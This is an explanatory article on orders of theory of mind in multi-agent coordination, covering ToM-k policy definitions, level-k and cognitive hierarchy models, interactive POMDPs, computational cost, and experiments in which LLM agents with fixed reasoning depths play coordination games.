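# Orders of theory of mind in multi-agent coordination: how ToM-k policies work and when deeper reasoning does not help

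## Coordination problems and beliefs about beliefs

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and intentions to another agent and use them to predict what that agent will do. The psychologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff introduced the idea to research in a 1978 paper on chimpanzees. Developmental psychologists then used it to study children, and researchers in game theory and artificial intelligence now build versions of it into software agents that have to work with a partner. People can also think about what someone else thinks about them, and the number of nested steps in this reasoning is the order of theory of mind. The order matters a good deal in coordination, where two agents want the same outcome but each has to guess the other's choice to get it.

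### A game with two good outcomes

Ann and Ben each choose option A or option B at the same time, without talking. Each gets 5 points if their choices differ and nothing if they match. In *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had agents that run on a large language model play this game.

| | Ben chooses A | Ben chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann chooses A** | 0 each | 5 each |
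| **Ann chooses B** | 5 each | 0 each |

A best response is the action with the highest expected payoff, given a prediction of what the other player will do. If Ann predicts that Ben will choose A, her best response is B. Players are in equilibrium when they choose rationally and also predict each other's strategies accurately (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2004, *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*). Two equilibria of this game yield the full 5 points. In one, Ann chooses A and Ben chooses B, and in the other they do the reverse. The payoffs don't favor either one, because swapping the labels A and B leaves the table unchanged.

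Even if Ann and Ben are both rational, they choose the same option and get nothing when they have the same information and follow the same deterministic rule. Their best shared rule is to choose at random. If each chooses A with probability p, their choices differ with probability 2p(1 − p). This is highest at p = 1/2, where the average payoff is 2.5 points. (Both flipping a coin is also an equilibrium, since A and B have the same expected payoff against a coin flip.) To average more, they need something that sets them apart, such as different roles, a shared history, or one player's correct belief about what the other will do.

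Games like this are coordination games. They have several good joint outcomes, and the players do well only if their actions fit together. In some of them, this means choosing the same action. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein et al., 2021) discusses a lever game in which two agents each pull one of ten levers and get nothing if they pull different ones.

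### Familiar partners and strangers

Two agents that train together can arrive at a convention by chance. Machine-learning researchers often train agents in self-play, where an agent plays with a fixed partner or a copy of itself until the pair does well. In the A/B game, one training run might end with the first player choosing A and another with the first player choosing B, and either pair scores 5. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) points out that the conventions learned in self-play are often arbitrary and work only among agents that trained together. Treutlein and colleagues give the example of robots that swerve to avoid collisions. Each training run settles on left or right at random, so robots from separate runs crash half the time.

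Cross-play exposes this. Researchers train several pairs separately and then match the first player of one pair with the second player of another. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu et al., 2020) treats the result as an easily obtained indication of whether a training method could produce agents that coordinate with people. Researchers usually record the scores in a square table with a row and a column for each training run, as *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) describes. The average along the diagonal is the self-play score, and the average of all the other cells is the cross-play score. In the A/B game, the diagonal would average 5. If the runs split at random between the two conventions, the other cells would average about 2.5, which is no better than choosing at random.

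Zero-shot coordination is the task of coordinating with an unfamiliar partner without joint training or prior agreement. Hu and colleagues introduced a slightly less strict version, in which the agents' designers may agree beforehand on a learning algorithm, but not on random seeds or conventions. In either version, the agent has to predict its partner's behavior without relying on shared habits.

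### From order zero to order two

Ann and Ben are now walking towards each other down a narrow corridor, with windows along one wall and doors along the other. Both are on the window side. They can pass if one takes the window side and the other takes the door side, which is the A/B game again.

At order zero, Ben does not think about what Ann has in mind. He is walking along the windows and keeps to them. At order one, Ann expects Ben to keep to the windows, so she moves to the doors. At order two, Ben reasons that Ann expects him to keep to the windows and will therefore move to the doors, so he can stay where he is.

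A ToM-k agent reasons to order k and, in the basic definition, assumes that its partner reasons to order k − 1. A zero-order agent can still learn what its partner does, but it has no notion that the partner has goals too. In *Higher-order theory of mind in Tacit Communication Game*, De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2015) compare their zero-order agent to someone working out a coffee machine with unlabelled buttons. If a button produces tea, the person expects tea from that button next time, whether or not they wanted tea.

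### Beliefs about facts and predictions of choices

"Higher order" can mean two different things, and researchers do not always say which they have in mind.

Theory of mind can mean nested beliefs about a fact, as in "She thinks that I know the door is locked." The example in *Syntactic Recursion Facilitates and Working Memory Predicts Recursive Theory of Mind* (2017) starts with David, who thinks there is a newspaper on the table. This is order zero, a thought about the world. If David thinks that Jessica knows about the newspaper, he is at order one, and if he thinks that Jack believes that Jessica knows, he is at order two.

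It can also mean nested predictions of choices, such as "she expects me to step left" in the corridor example. These predictions start from an assumption, rather than a checkable fact, about what a person does when he is not thinking about the other. Each further layer adds a best response, so if the assumption is wrong, all the predictions built on it can be wrong too. By contrast, a nested belief about a locked door does not by itself determine what anyone should do.

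Wilson, Hruby and colleagues (2023), in *Is Recursive "Mindreading" Really an Exception to Limitations on Recursive Thinking?*, point out that some situations can be described in terms of either beliefs or choices. In a game of hide-and-seek with two players and two hiding places, an onlooker can ask what each player thinks or what each will choose, and the complexity grows in the same way. There are four possibilities at the first level, and the number doubles with each further level, reaching 64 at the fifth. A ToM-k agent avoids most of this growth by following a single chain with one predicted choice per level, but it has to assume that its partner reasons along that chain.

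There is some evidence that recognising a nested belief is easier than using one to predict behaviour. Valle, Massaro and colleagues (2015), in *Theory of Mind Development in Adolescence and Early Adulthood*, gave 110 Italian students two tasks. When the students only had to choose the correct description of a character's third-order mental state, they averaged 0.84 out of 1. When they had to use a third-order false belief to predict what a character would do, and justify the answer, they averaged 0.40 out of 1.5, compared with 0.87 for a second-order belief. The size of the gap between the tasks means little, because they were scored on different scales and the prediction task had only three belief questions. The students were also predicting what a story character would do, which is different from choosing an action of their own.

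In simple matrix games, the order of a ToM-k agent is the number of nested predictions it makes about choices. When one player knows something that the other does not, such as the goal or a hidden card, the nesting also includes beliefs about facts.

### The Vygotskian intelligence hypothesis

Work on human evolution gives one reason to expect deeper reasoning to help cooperation. In 1976 Nicholas Humphrey proposed that social competition drove the evolution of primate intelligence, since individuals who could outsmart their rivals had an advantage. Moll and Tomasello (2007), in *Cooperation and human cognition*, accept this for primates in general but argue that cooperation drove the evolution of uniquely human abilities. They call this the Vygotskian intelligence hypothesis, after the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who held that children's cognitive skills grow out of their interactions with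 other people.

Their evidence compares apes with small children. In one experiment, a human stared at whichever of two containers held food, and none of six chimpanzees used the cue. Yet when chimpanzees competed for food, subordinates left the pieces that a dominant animal could see and went for the ones it could not. In other experiments, a human partner suddenly stopped in the middle of a joint task. The three young chimpanzees never tried to bring the partner back, but every child, at 18 or 24 months, tried at least once.

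These experiments are about shared goals and the willingness to cooperate. None of them varied the order of anyone's reasoning, so they don't show that higher-order reasoning improves cooperation. De Weerd and colleagues treat that claim as a hypothesis to test, and they give reasons to doubt it. Lions and wolves hunt together using fixed roles and simple cues, and in simulations many forms of cooperation evolve from simple mechanisms. *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?* (2017) also disputes the starting point, arguing that monkeys and apes live in groups that are themselves cooperative solutions to problems such as predators, and that a special explanation for a single species should be a last resort.

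De Weerd and colleagues reach a narrower conclusion. Once two players in a purely cooperative game have found an equilibrium, both want to keep it, so theory of mind is of little further use. If it helps, it probably helps them find an equilibrium sooner.

### How many steps people take

Psychologists have mostly measured depth with stories, while economists have used games. The stories used to give much higher numbers. Participants read about several characters and judged statements about who knew that someone else was worried about what a third person thought. Researchers reported that most adults could manage four or five nested steps. Wilson and colleagues found that a reader who follows only part of the chain often still gets the right answer. For one nine-level question, 14 of the 16 shortened versions had the same answer as the full one. They wrote new stories that were better at catching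 this. On level-five questions, participants got 80% right with the old stories and 17% with the new ones. In a second study, participants got 15% right with the new stories, but 45% when the experimenters offered large bonuses, encouraged them to take their time and helped them with a strategy, so at least part of the limit is effort.

The best-known game for measuring depth of reasoning is a guessing game. Everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the number closest to two thirds of the average wins. Even if all the others say 100, nobody should go above 67. If the others work that out, nobody should go above 45. Repeating this reasoning leads to zero, the only equilibrium. Real groups typically average between 20 and 35. Camerer and colleagues explain this with a cognitive hierarchy model, in which step-zero players choose at random and everyone else best-responds to a mixture of the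 players who take fewer steps. An average of about 1.5 steps fits the data from many games. In the guessing game, the estimated average was 1.0 steps for a group of chief executives, 3.0 for students at Caltech and 3.7 for game theorists.

Steps in this model do not correspond exactly to orders of theory of mind. A player who takes one step is responding to random play, which does not require attributing thoughts to anyone. De Weerd and colleagues' *Theory of mind in the Mod game* (2014) therefore equates one step roughly with order zero. It describes the average of 1.5 steps as approximately first-order, although by its own conversion that average falls between orders zero and one. Other researchers number their levels differently, so figures from two papers can differ by one even when the researchers agree about what people do.

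People seem to reason more deeply when they play the same game repeatedly. In *A neural signature of adaptive mentalization*, Buergi, Aydogan and colleagues (2026) had 553 people play repeated versions of rock-paper-scissors. In these games, a level-0 player repeats whatever she has favoured recently. If Sally has been playing paper, Anne at level 1 expects paper and plays scissors, and Sally at level 2 expects scissors and plays rock. Some participants faced artificial opponents that stayed at level 0, 1 or 2 for 40 rounds at a time. Using their model, the researchers estimated that 79% of them could reach level 3, the level needed to beat a level-2 opponent. No opponent required deeper reasoning than that, so the experiment could not show the limit of their ability. Rock-paper-scissors also rewards players for outguessing an opponent, so the results are weak evidence about how deeply people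 reason when the other person wants the same thing they do.

### When one more order matters

People's theory of mind is limited in depth and varies widely, which is odd if it is so useful. Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014), in *Theory of Mind: Did Evolution Fool Us?*, ask whether limited depth might itself be adaptive. Coordination games give some reason to take this idea seriously, because in some of them reasoning one order deeper changes nothing.

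In the stag hunt, another coordination game, each of two players chooses between a risky option, which pays 1 if both choose it and 0 otherwise, and a safe option, which always pays some amount x between 0 and 1. A player who expects the other to choose at random expects 1/2 from the risky option and takes it if x is below 1/2. Camerer and colleagues show that players who take more steps of reasoning make the same choice. Adding a third player, however, lowers the threshold to 1/4, because the risky option then pays only if both of the others choose it, which happens a quarter of the time if they choose at random.

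An extra order can also do harm. Mu and colleagues describe two drivers who meet on a narrow road. Each allows for the other, and they swerve to the same side and collide. The same thing happens in the corridor if Ann and Ben are both at order one. Each expects the other to keep to the windows, so both step across to the doors. If one of them had been at order zero, they would have passed. If only Ben goes up to order two, he stays by the windows and they pass. If Ann goes up with him, both stay by the windows and block each other again. Whether one more order improves the result for the pair therefore depends on what the partner is doing.

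## How ToM-0, ToM-1 and ToM-2 policies are defined

A policy is a rule that gives an agent an action for every situation it may face. Mu and colleagues define one policy for each order of theory of mind and build each policy above ToM-0 from the one an order below. These definitions apply to games in which two agents always receive the same reward, so neither gains by misleading the other.

### The recursive definition

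Let s be the state, meaning whatever the agents can observe before they act. In the repeated A/B game, the state is a record of earlier choices, and in a grid game it is both players' positions. Let a be Ann's action and b be Ben's. The value Q(s, a, b) is the total reward the pair can expect if they start with these actions in state s, counting the reward now in full, the reward one step later multiplied by γ, the reward after that multiplied by γ², and so on. The discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1, so later rewards count for less.

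Ann's policy at order k is πₖ and Ben's is ρₖ. The expression argmaxₐ means "the action a that makes the following quantity largest".

| Order | Ann's prediction of Ben's action | Ann's own action |
|---|---|---|
| ToM-0 | none | π₀(s) = argmaxₐ Q(s, a) |
| ToM-1 | ρ₀(s) | π₁(s) = argmaxₐ Q(s, a, ρ₀(s)) |
| ToM-2 | ρ₁(s) | π₂(s) = argmaxₐ Q(s, a, ρ₁(s)) |
| ToM-k, for k above 0 | ρₖ₋₁(s) | πₖ(s) = argmaxₐ Q(s, a, ρₖ₋₁(s)) |

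At order zero, Ann treats Ben as part of the environment. At order one, she works out what Ben would do at order zero and picks the best action to go with it. At order two, she works out what Ben would do at order one. He would expect her to act at order zero, so she starts with her own ToM-0 action, works out Ben's best response to it, and then picks her best response to his. Ben's policies are defined the same way, with the roles swapped.

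Ann predicts a single action and treats it as certain, so she cannot represent that Ben will probably choose A but might choose B.

Mu and colleagues use Q to define what a rational agent would choose, but their agents use a language model instead of calculating Q. The model reads a description of the state, predicts the partner's action by calling a simulated agent one order lower, and uses that prediction to pick an action.

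### What the order-zero agent assumes about its partner

The ToM-0 rule leaves something out. Q needs a pair of actions, but the rule compares Ann's actions on their own. In the A/B game, choosing A is worth 5 if Ben chooses B and nothing if he chooses A, so Ann cannot put a value on A without some assumption about Ben. If she expects him to choose b with probability p(b), the missing value is

Q(s, a) = Σ p(b) · Q(s, a, b), summed over Ben's possible actions.

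This base-level assumption takes no theory of mind, but every higher order rests on it, and researchers have filled it in differently.

The simplest assumption is that the partner will repeat its last move. Mu and colleagues do not state this assumption, but it fits how their agents behave in the version of the A/B game where agents see only the partner's previous choice. After a round in which both players chose the same option, a ToM-1 agent expects its partner to switch, which is what a ToM-0 agent does if it expects the other player to repeat its move. In the other version, agents see how often the partner has chosen each option, which suggests that they predict its next move from those frequencies.

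Economists more often start from a player who chooses at random. In *Identifying level-$k$ reasoning in repeated games* (2026), for example, the lowest type gives every strategy the same probability. Camerer and colleagues call this a placeholder that later work could relax, but it also helps them fit their model. They multiply the probabilities the model assigns to all the choices people made, and including random players keeps any single choice from having probability zero, which would make the whole product zero. *Computational Models of Human Decision-Making with Application to the Internet of Everything* (2020) similarly notes that random players account for mistakes when a model has no other way to represent them.

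A third approach lets the order-zero agent learn. After each round, the ToM-0 agents of de Weerd and colleagues mix their old belief with what they have just seen, in proportions set by a learning speed λ. An agent with λ = 0 never changes its belief, and one with λ = 1 expects the last round to repeat. *The Social Bayesian Brain* (Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau, 2014) uses a statistical version, in which the agent assumes that its opponent's tendency to pick one option drifts over time. A faster assumed drift gives recent choices more weight. If the agent assumes no drift, its forecast approaches the overall frequency of the opponent's choices. Game theorists call forecasting from this frequency fictitious play.

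A partner that learns is harder to predict, because the agent one order up must also know how that partner learns. De Weerd and colleagues' ToM-1 agent assumes that others learn at the same speed as it does. In Devaine and colleagues' model, the agent uses the moves it observes to estimate how much drift its opponent assumes and how random the opponent's choices are.

### One state, worked by hand

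Suppose Ann and Ben have played five rounds of the A/B game.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | A | A | A | B | A |
| Ben | B | B | A | B | A |

They matched in each of the last three rounds and got nothing. Ann must now choose for round six. We count only that round (γ = 0) to keep the arithmetic short.

Suppose a player at order zero expects the partner to repeat its last move. At order zero, Ann expects Ben to choose A again, so A is worth 0 to her and B is worth 5. She chooses B. At order one, she predicts what Ben would do at order zero. He last saw her choose A, so he would choose B, and her best response is A. At order two, she predicts what Ben would do at order one. He would expect her to switch to B, as she does at order zero, so he would stay with A, and her best response is B.

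To simulate Ben, Ann needs her own last move as well as his, because he reacts to hers. The state must therefore contain both players' moves, even though a ToM-0 agent looks only at its partner's.

Now suppose the order-zero agent predicts the other player's choice from the frequencies of their past choices. Ben has chosen A in two rounds out of five, so at order zero Ann expects 5 × 3/5 = 3 points from A and 5 × 2/5 = 2 from B, and she chooses A. Ann has chosen A in four rounds out of five, so Ben at order zero would expect 1 point from A and 4 from B, and would choose B. At order one, Ann predicts that Ben will choose B, so she chooses A. At order two, she expects Ben to predict her A and respond with B, so she also chooses A.

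| Rule at order zero | Ann at ToM-0 | Ann at ToM-1 | Ann at ToM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to the partner's last move | B | A | B |
| Best response to the partner's frequencies | A | A | A |
| Best response to a partner who chooses at random | tie | tie | tie |
| Repeat one's own last move | A | B | A |

Starting the hierarchy from random play gives Ann no basis for choosing between the two options in this game, because each is worth 2.5 points against a coin flip. If Ben also settles ties with a coin flip, Ann is still indifferent at orders one and two. Assuming that Ben will adapt to whatever she does doesn't help either, because both options are then worth 5 points.

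The last row uses the rule from the corridor, where Ben at order zero kept to the windows whatever Ann was doing. Every choice in it is the opposite of the one in the first row. So anyone who sees Ann choose A and calls her a first-order reasoner is also making a claim about what people do at order zero.

The learning speed λ can also change Ann's choice. Suppose she starts out believing that Ben is equally likely to choose A or B, and updates this belief after each of the five rounds. With λ = 0.5, she ends up giving A a probability of 0.64, so at order zero she chooses B. With λ = 0.2, the probability is 0.49, so she chooses A.

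### A partner exactly one level below

Mu and colleagues' recursion has the same form as level-k reasoning, a model from behavioural game theory that builds on a 1995 paper by the economist Rosemarie Nagel. A level-0 player follows some non-strategic rule, a level-1 player best-responds to level 0, a level-2 player best-responds to level 1, and so on. The level-0 rule and the payoffs determine one action, or one set of tied actions, for each level.

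Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, point out that with a finite set of actions, the sequence of actions at successive levels must eventually return to an earlier one. Since each action depends only on the one before, the sequence then settles on a single action or cycles through several. With the last-move rule, the A/B game above has a cycle of two, so ToM-2 acts like ToM-0 and ToM-3 like ToM-1.

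They give another example from a negotiation game. Two agents each claim a bundle from a pool of items, and neither gets anything if the claims add up to more than the pool. The best response to any claim is to claim everything left. Level 1 therefore claims what level 0 left, and level 2 claims the same bundle as level 0. To tell the levels apart, Zhang and Sarkar built a game for five players arranged in a ring. In this game, level 0 chooses 20, levels 1 to 9 choose 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16 and 13 in turn, and level 10 returns to 20.

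Some versions of the model make less definite predictions. In *Identifying level-$k$ reasoning in repeated games*, players make errors, and a level-2 player allows for the chance that a level-1 player will make one.

### A mixture of lower levels

In the cognitive hierarchy of Camerer and colleagues, the number of thinking steps in the population follows a Poisson distribution, in which the share of players who take h steps is

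f(h) = e^(−τ) · τ^h / h!

where τ is the average number of steps. A player who takes k steps knows the relative shares of those who take fewer, but ignores everyone else. Her belief that an opponent takes h steps is f(h) divided by the sum of f(0) to f(k − 1). For a two-step player and τ = 1.5, this gives 0.4 for zero steps and 0.6 for one.

Ann can apply the same weights to orders of theory of mind. Under the last-move rule, Ben would choose B at order zero and A at order one after the five rounds above. At order two, Ann gives A a probability of 0.6 and chooses B, as she did before. If τ were below 1, she would think order zero more common than order one, expect B and choose A. *Towards Practical Planning to Predict and Exploit Intentions* (Hoang and Low, 2013) gives all lower levels equal weight when nothing better is known. With those weights, Ann would be indifferent between A and B.

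The difference from strict level-k matters more when many players have to split between options. Camerer and colleagues describe a game in which a large number of firms decide simultaneously whether to enter a market. Entering pays 1 if the share of firms that enter is no larger than demand d, and 0 otherwise. Staying out pays 0.5. Since half of the random players enter, one-step players enter only if d is above 0.5. If two-step players thought everyone else took exactly one step, they would enter only if d were below 0.5, and the pattern would flip again at each further step.

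With the mixture and τ = 1.5, two-step players assume that a share of 0.4 of their opponents are random players, half of whom enter, and that the rest are one-step players. When demand d is below 0.5, they expect only random players to enter, for a total share of 0.2, so they enter if d is above 0.2. When d is above 0.5, they expect the one-step players to enter too, which raises the share to 0.8, so they enter only if d is above 0.8. Two-step players therefore enter in some of the cases where too few simpler players do. Adding up all the types, the model predicts that total entry broadly rises with demand, as it does in experiments.

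As k grows, the beliefs in a cognitive hierarchy get closer to the true shares of players at each level, so a player who already thinks many steps ahead gains almost nothing from another step. In strict level-k, the beliefs get further from the truth, because very few people reason at the level just below a very high one. The cognitive hierarchy's mixture of levels requires an extra assumption about how common each level is. Researchers can give every level its own beliefs about this, but that adds several parameters.

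### Nested beliefs when some facts are hidden

The definitions so far assume that both agents see the state. If Ben holds a card that Ann cannot see, she has to form beliefs about that card and about what Ben believes about her card. In *Logic in the Lab* (2013), order zero concerns facts about the world, and each higher order models the reasoning of the order below.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2005), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, turned this idea into a planning method. They extended the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard description of one agent that acts without seeing the full state. The agent keeps a probability for each possible state, updates these probabilities after every observation, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Their interactive POMDP adds a model of the other agent to the state, so Ann keeps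 probabilities over pairs of a world state and a model of Ben.

Some models of Ben are simple. He may choose every action with equal probability, or follow a fixed distribution that Ann has to learn. Others describe him as a rational agent with beliefs and preferences of his own. Because his beliefs may include a model of Ann, the nesting could go on forever, so Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi cut it off:

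- At level 0, Ann has beliefs about the state of the world only and treats Ben's actions as noise.
- At level 1, she has beliefs about the state and about which simple or level-0 model describes Ben.
- At level 2, his possible models include level-1 agents, who have beliefs about her in turn.

The running example has two doors, with a tiger behind one. An agent earns 10 points for opening the other door and loses 100 for opening the tiger's door. It can instead listen for a growl, losing 1 point, and the growl comes from the correct side 85% of the time. An agent acting alone with one move left should listen if it is less than 90% sure where the tiger is, because at 90% opening the other door is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, the same as listening. In the two-agent version, the tiger is placed at random again after either agent opens a door. Each agent also hears a creak that indicates,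 with 90% accuracy, what the other one did.

Two growls from the left now mean less to Ann, because Ben may have opened a door in between. At level 0, she assumes a fixed chance that each door opens on any turn, such as 10%. At level 1, she can do better by tracking what Ben has probably heard. She predicts his action for each combination of tiger position and belief he might hold. Then she works out how each growl or creak he could have heard would change his belief. Finally, she updates her own probabilities using what she heard herself. If Ben has probably heard several growls from the same side, she can expect him to open a door soon.

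This combines nested beliefs about a fact with nested predictions of a choice. It also drops the assumption that Ann knows Ben's level, since her belief can be spread over several models of him. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* applies interactive POMDPs to a buyer and a seller, but each agent models its partner only as exactly one level below itself.

### Converting between labels

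A level-1 player who best-responds to random play is roughly a ToM-0 agent, but Hoang and Low call the same player level 0. They use the nested Markov decision process (nested MDP), which is simpler than the related interactive POMDP and lets both agents see the whole state. The buyer and seller model starts at ToM(−1), a buyer who just learns from rewards, so its ToM(0) seller already infers what that buyer wants.

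| What the agent does | ToM-k | Level-k, cognitive hierarchy | Nested MDP | Buyer and seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows a fixed or random rule | no label | 0 | no label | no label |
| Chooses well without modelling the other as a mind | ToM-0 | 1 | 0 | ToM(−1) |
| Responds to the agent in the row above | ToM-1 | 2 | 1 | ToM(0) |
| Responds to the agent in the row above | ToM-2 | 3 | 2 | ToM(1) |

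The conversion between levels and ToM orders is only approximate. A level-1 player in a one-shot game responds to a distribution that the researcher fixed in advance, while a ToM-0 agent in a repeated game may learn from its partner's moves. Cognitive hierarchy models also fit the conversion poorly, because a player who takes three steps responds to a mix of players who take fewer steps.

Sometimes a paper's k values need no conversion. In *Evolution of a theory of mind*, two players take turns, and either can end the game. A k = 0 agent ends it at the first opportunity after a step fixed by its prior belief. Because this is a rule rather than a best response, k = 0 belongs in the first row and k = 1 in the second if we classify agents by how they calculate. But the k = 1 agent also attributes a belief to its partner. The corridor example in which Ben keeps to the windows raises the same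 problem. Readers should check what the lowest-order agent does before comparing two papers.

### How the cost grows

In the basic definition, each order adds one best response, so a ToM-k agent works out k + 1 choices in a single chain. A ToM-2 agent works out three choices, and a ToM-10 agent works out eleven.

Mixing the lower orders need not take much more computation if the agent stores its results. An agent that recalculated every lower order each time would make 2^k calculations, or 1,024 at order ten. If it saves each player's policy at each order, the number of calculations grows in proportion to k. Hoang and Low show that, if the number of available actions is treated as a constant, planning in a nested MDP takes time proportional to k · h · |S|², where h is the number of steps to plan ahead and |S| is the number of states.

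This shortcut doesn't work when information is hidden, because Ben's action then depends on his beliefs, and Ann has to consider many beliefs he might hold. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi estimate that if she considers M models at each level, level l requires solving about M^l ordinary POMDPs. With ten models per level, that is about 100 at level 2 and 1,000 at level 3. Each POMDP is hard to solve, and no algorithm can exactly solve every POMDP with an unlimited planning horizon.

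Approximation reduces this growth but doesn't eliminate it. In *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2009), the agent keeps a sample of possible states and partner models instead of the full belief. But each sampled partner needs its own sample, so 100 samples per level become about 10,000 after two levels. Hoang and Low avoid these nested samples by assuming that the partner sees everything and plans with a nested MDP. They expect this to be a good substitute when the agents' sensors and movements are accurate.

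Another way to reduce computation is to guess which possibilities are likely and consider only those. Jha, Le and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Amortized Inference for Nested Multi-agent Reasoning*, simulated Alice, who wants to put two particular blocks together, and Bob, who tries to help or hinder her without knowing which two. An observer has to infer Bob's goal, which depends on what he thinks Alice wants. With 45 possible goals for Alice and two for Bob, there are 90 combinations. Jha and colleagues trained a neural network to pick out likely ones, and with only six samples the observer was about as accurate as when it checked all 90. The network's best guess about Alice's goal was right only around 17% of the time, but it only had to be better than random because the observer then tested the network's guesses against what Alice and Bob did.

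### Partners of the same order

A ToM-k agent with k above 0 assumes that its partner is of order k-1, so it is always wrong about a partner of its own order, and more computing power cannot correct the error. Two such agents cannot both be right about each other, because each would have to be one order above the other. A ToM-0 agent avoids this error only because it has no belief about its partner's order.

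An agent can be wrong about its partner's order and still predict its partner's choice correctly. If Ann chose A in the last round and Ben chose B, under the last-move rule both repeat their choices at every order. But if both chose A and both reason at order one, each stays with A because they expect the other to switch, and both predictions are wrong.

Camerer and colleagues considered letting players recognise others at their own level. Such a player cannot simply work upwards from level 0, because her best choice depends on the choices of players who reason as she does. The solution has to be a fixed point, a choice that is a best response to a group that includes players making the same choice. They found that this version was harder to solve and fitted the data worse in the five data sets where they compared the two versions.

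Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi describe a more general limit. To be optimal against every possible partner, an agent would have to model partners that are modelling it, and this self-reference leads to an impossibility result similar to Gödel's incompleteness theorem. They therefore accept that their agents may fail to predict more sophisticated ones.

In the A/B game, a fixed point would not help Ann and Ben much anyway. If both know that they follow the same policy, the only policy that is a best response to itself is the coin flip, which averages 2.5 points. By contrast, a ToM-0 agent using the last-move rule and a ToM-1 agent would score 5 after a round in which both chose A.

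## Why some pairings of depths fail to coordinate

Suppose Ann and Ben both chose A in the last round of the A/B game, so neither scored, and each must now decide whether to switch. If an order-zero player expects the other to repeat its last choice, the two players' orders determine what happens in every later round.

### After a failed round

Ann's choices are the same as in the earlier five-round example. She switches to B at order zero, stays with A at order one and switches to B at order two. Ben is in the same position, so he does what she would do at each order. The table shows the points each of them gets in the next round.

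| | Ben at ToM-0 (switches) | Ben at ToM-1 (stays) | Ben at ToM-2 (switches) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann at ToM-0 (switches)** | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| **Ann at ToM-1 (stays)** | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| **Ann at ToM-2 (switches)** | 0 | 5 | 0 |

A pair that succeeds once keeps succeeding, because players at every order then repeat their choices.

A pair that fails to coordinate keeps failing in later rounds. Two ToM-1 players both stay with A in every round. Two ToM-0 players both switch to B, then both switch back to A, and so on. Two ToM-2 players also switch back and forth together, as do a ToM-0 player and a ToM-2 player.

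Over 15 rounds, the successful pairs collect 75 points and the others get nothing. Players who toss a coin in every round would average 37.5. If they toss a coin only after a failed round and otherwise repeat their last choice, they fail about once before they separate, and average about 70. This rule needs no theory of mind, yet it scores far more than five of the nine pairings in the table.

Each order responds to the one below, so even orders switch after a failed round and odd orders stay. Two players succeed if one has an odd order and the other an even order, and they fail otherwise.

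Mu and colleagues describe the successful pairs as having aligned orders, meaning orders that differ by exactly one. The deeper agent is right about its partner's order, but the other agent is wrong if it models its partner at all. For example, a ToM-1 agent mistakes a ToM-2 partner for a ToM-0 agent. This does no harm in the A/B game because ToM-0 and ToM-2 agents make the same choice. Even if they chose differently, the pair would score as long as one agent responded correctly to what the other actually did.

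### Experiments with fixed orders

Mu and colleagues tested this with agents running on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight language model. They fixed each agent's order at 0, 1 or 2 and ran every pairing 30 times on each of five tasks. They set the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, to a low 0.1.

Two of the tasks were the last-choice and counts versions of the A/B game, each with 15 rounds. Every game began from a failed round.

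The next two tasks took place on small grids. Each agent had to reach its own target square, and both moved at the same time, one square per step. They could not share a square, swap squares in a single step or enter each other's target. On the first grid, the agents had to choose routes that did not block each other. The second grid was narrower, so one agent had to back away briefly from its target to let the other through. A run ended after 30 steps if the agents had not finished.

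The last task came from Overcooked, a cooking game that researchers often use to study teamwork. Two agents had 100 steps to put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps for the soup to cook, put it on a plate and deliver it. The kitchen was symmetrical, which made it harder for the agents to divide the work.

The table shows average results, with aligned pairs first. More points and fewer steps are better. Runs that hit the limit count as 30 or 100 steps.

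| Player 1, player 2 | A/B game, last choice (points) | A/B game, counts (points) | First grid (steps) | Second grid (steps) | Overcooked (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToM-0, ToM-1 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 6.0 | 8.1 | 44.2 |
| ToM-1, ToM-0 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 6.0 | 7.1 | 43.8 |
| ToM-1, ToM-2 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 6.1 | 7.1 | 48.9 |
| ToM-2, ToM-1 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 5.9 | 7.9 | 51.0 |
| ToM-0, ToM-0 | 0.0 | 11.7 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 100.0 |
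| ToM-0, ToM-2 | 0.0 | 16.0 | 28.2 | 30.0 | 95.0 |
| ToM-2, ToM-0 | 0.0 | 22.0 | 30.0 | 29.9 | 99.1 |
| ToM-1, ToM-1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 23.4 | 30.0 | 96.4 |
| ToM-2, ToM-2 | 0.0 | 12.3 | 29.7 | 30.0 | 83.5 |

When the agents saw only the last choice, the results matched the derivation exactly. Agents that follow the rules perfectly would get the same zeros, so the zeros are unlikely to be caused by the mistakes language models often make with nested predictions.

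The derivation also helps explain why some failing pairs scored a little when they saw counts. Suppose both agents have chosen A once. Two ToM-0 agents expect A and switch to B. Each has now chosen A once and B once, so the counts are tied. This happens every second round, and a little randomness in the model's output can then lead the agents to choose differently. Two ToM-1 agents stay with A, so the count for A keeps growing and there is never a tie. The ToM-1 pair was the only one that scored nothing when agents saw counts.

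In the grid and cooking tasks, the agents got in each other's way. Mu and colleagues describe two agents in Overcooked that were both heading for the pot. One was an adaptive agent, which estimates other agents' orders. When the other was a ToM-0 agent, it ignored the adaptive agent, and the two tried to step onto the same square. A ToM-1 agent in the same situation expected the adaptive agent to move there and waited.

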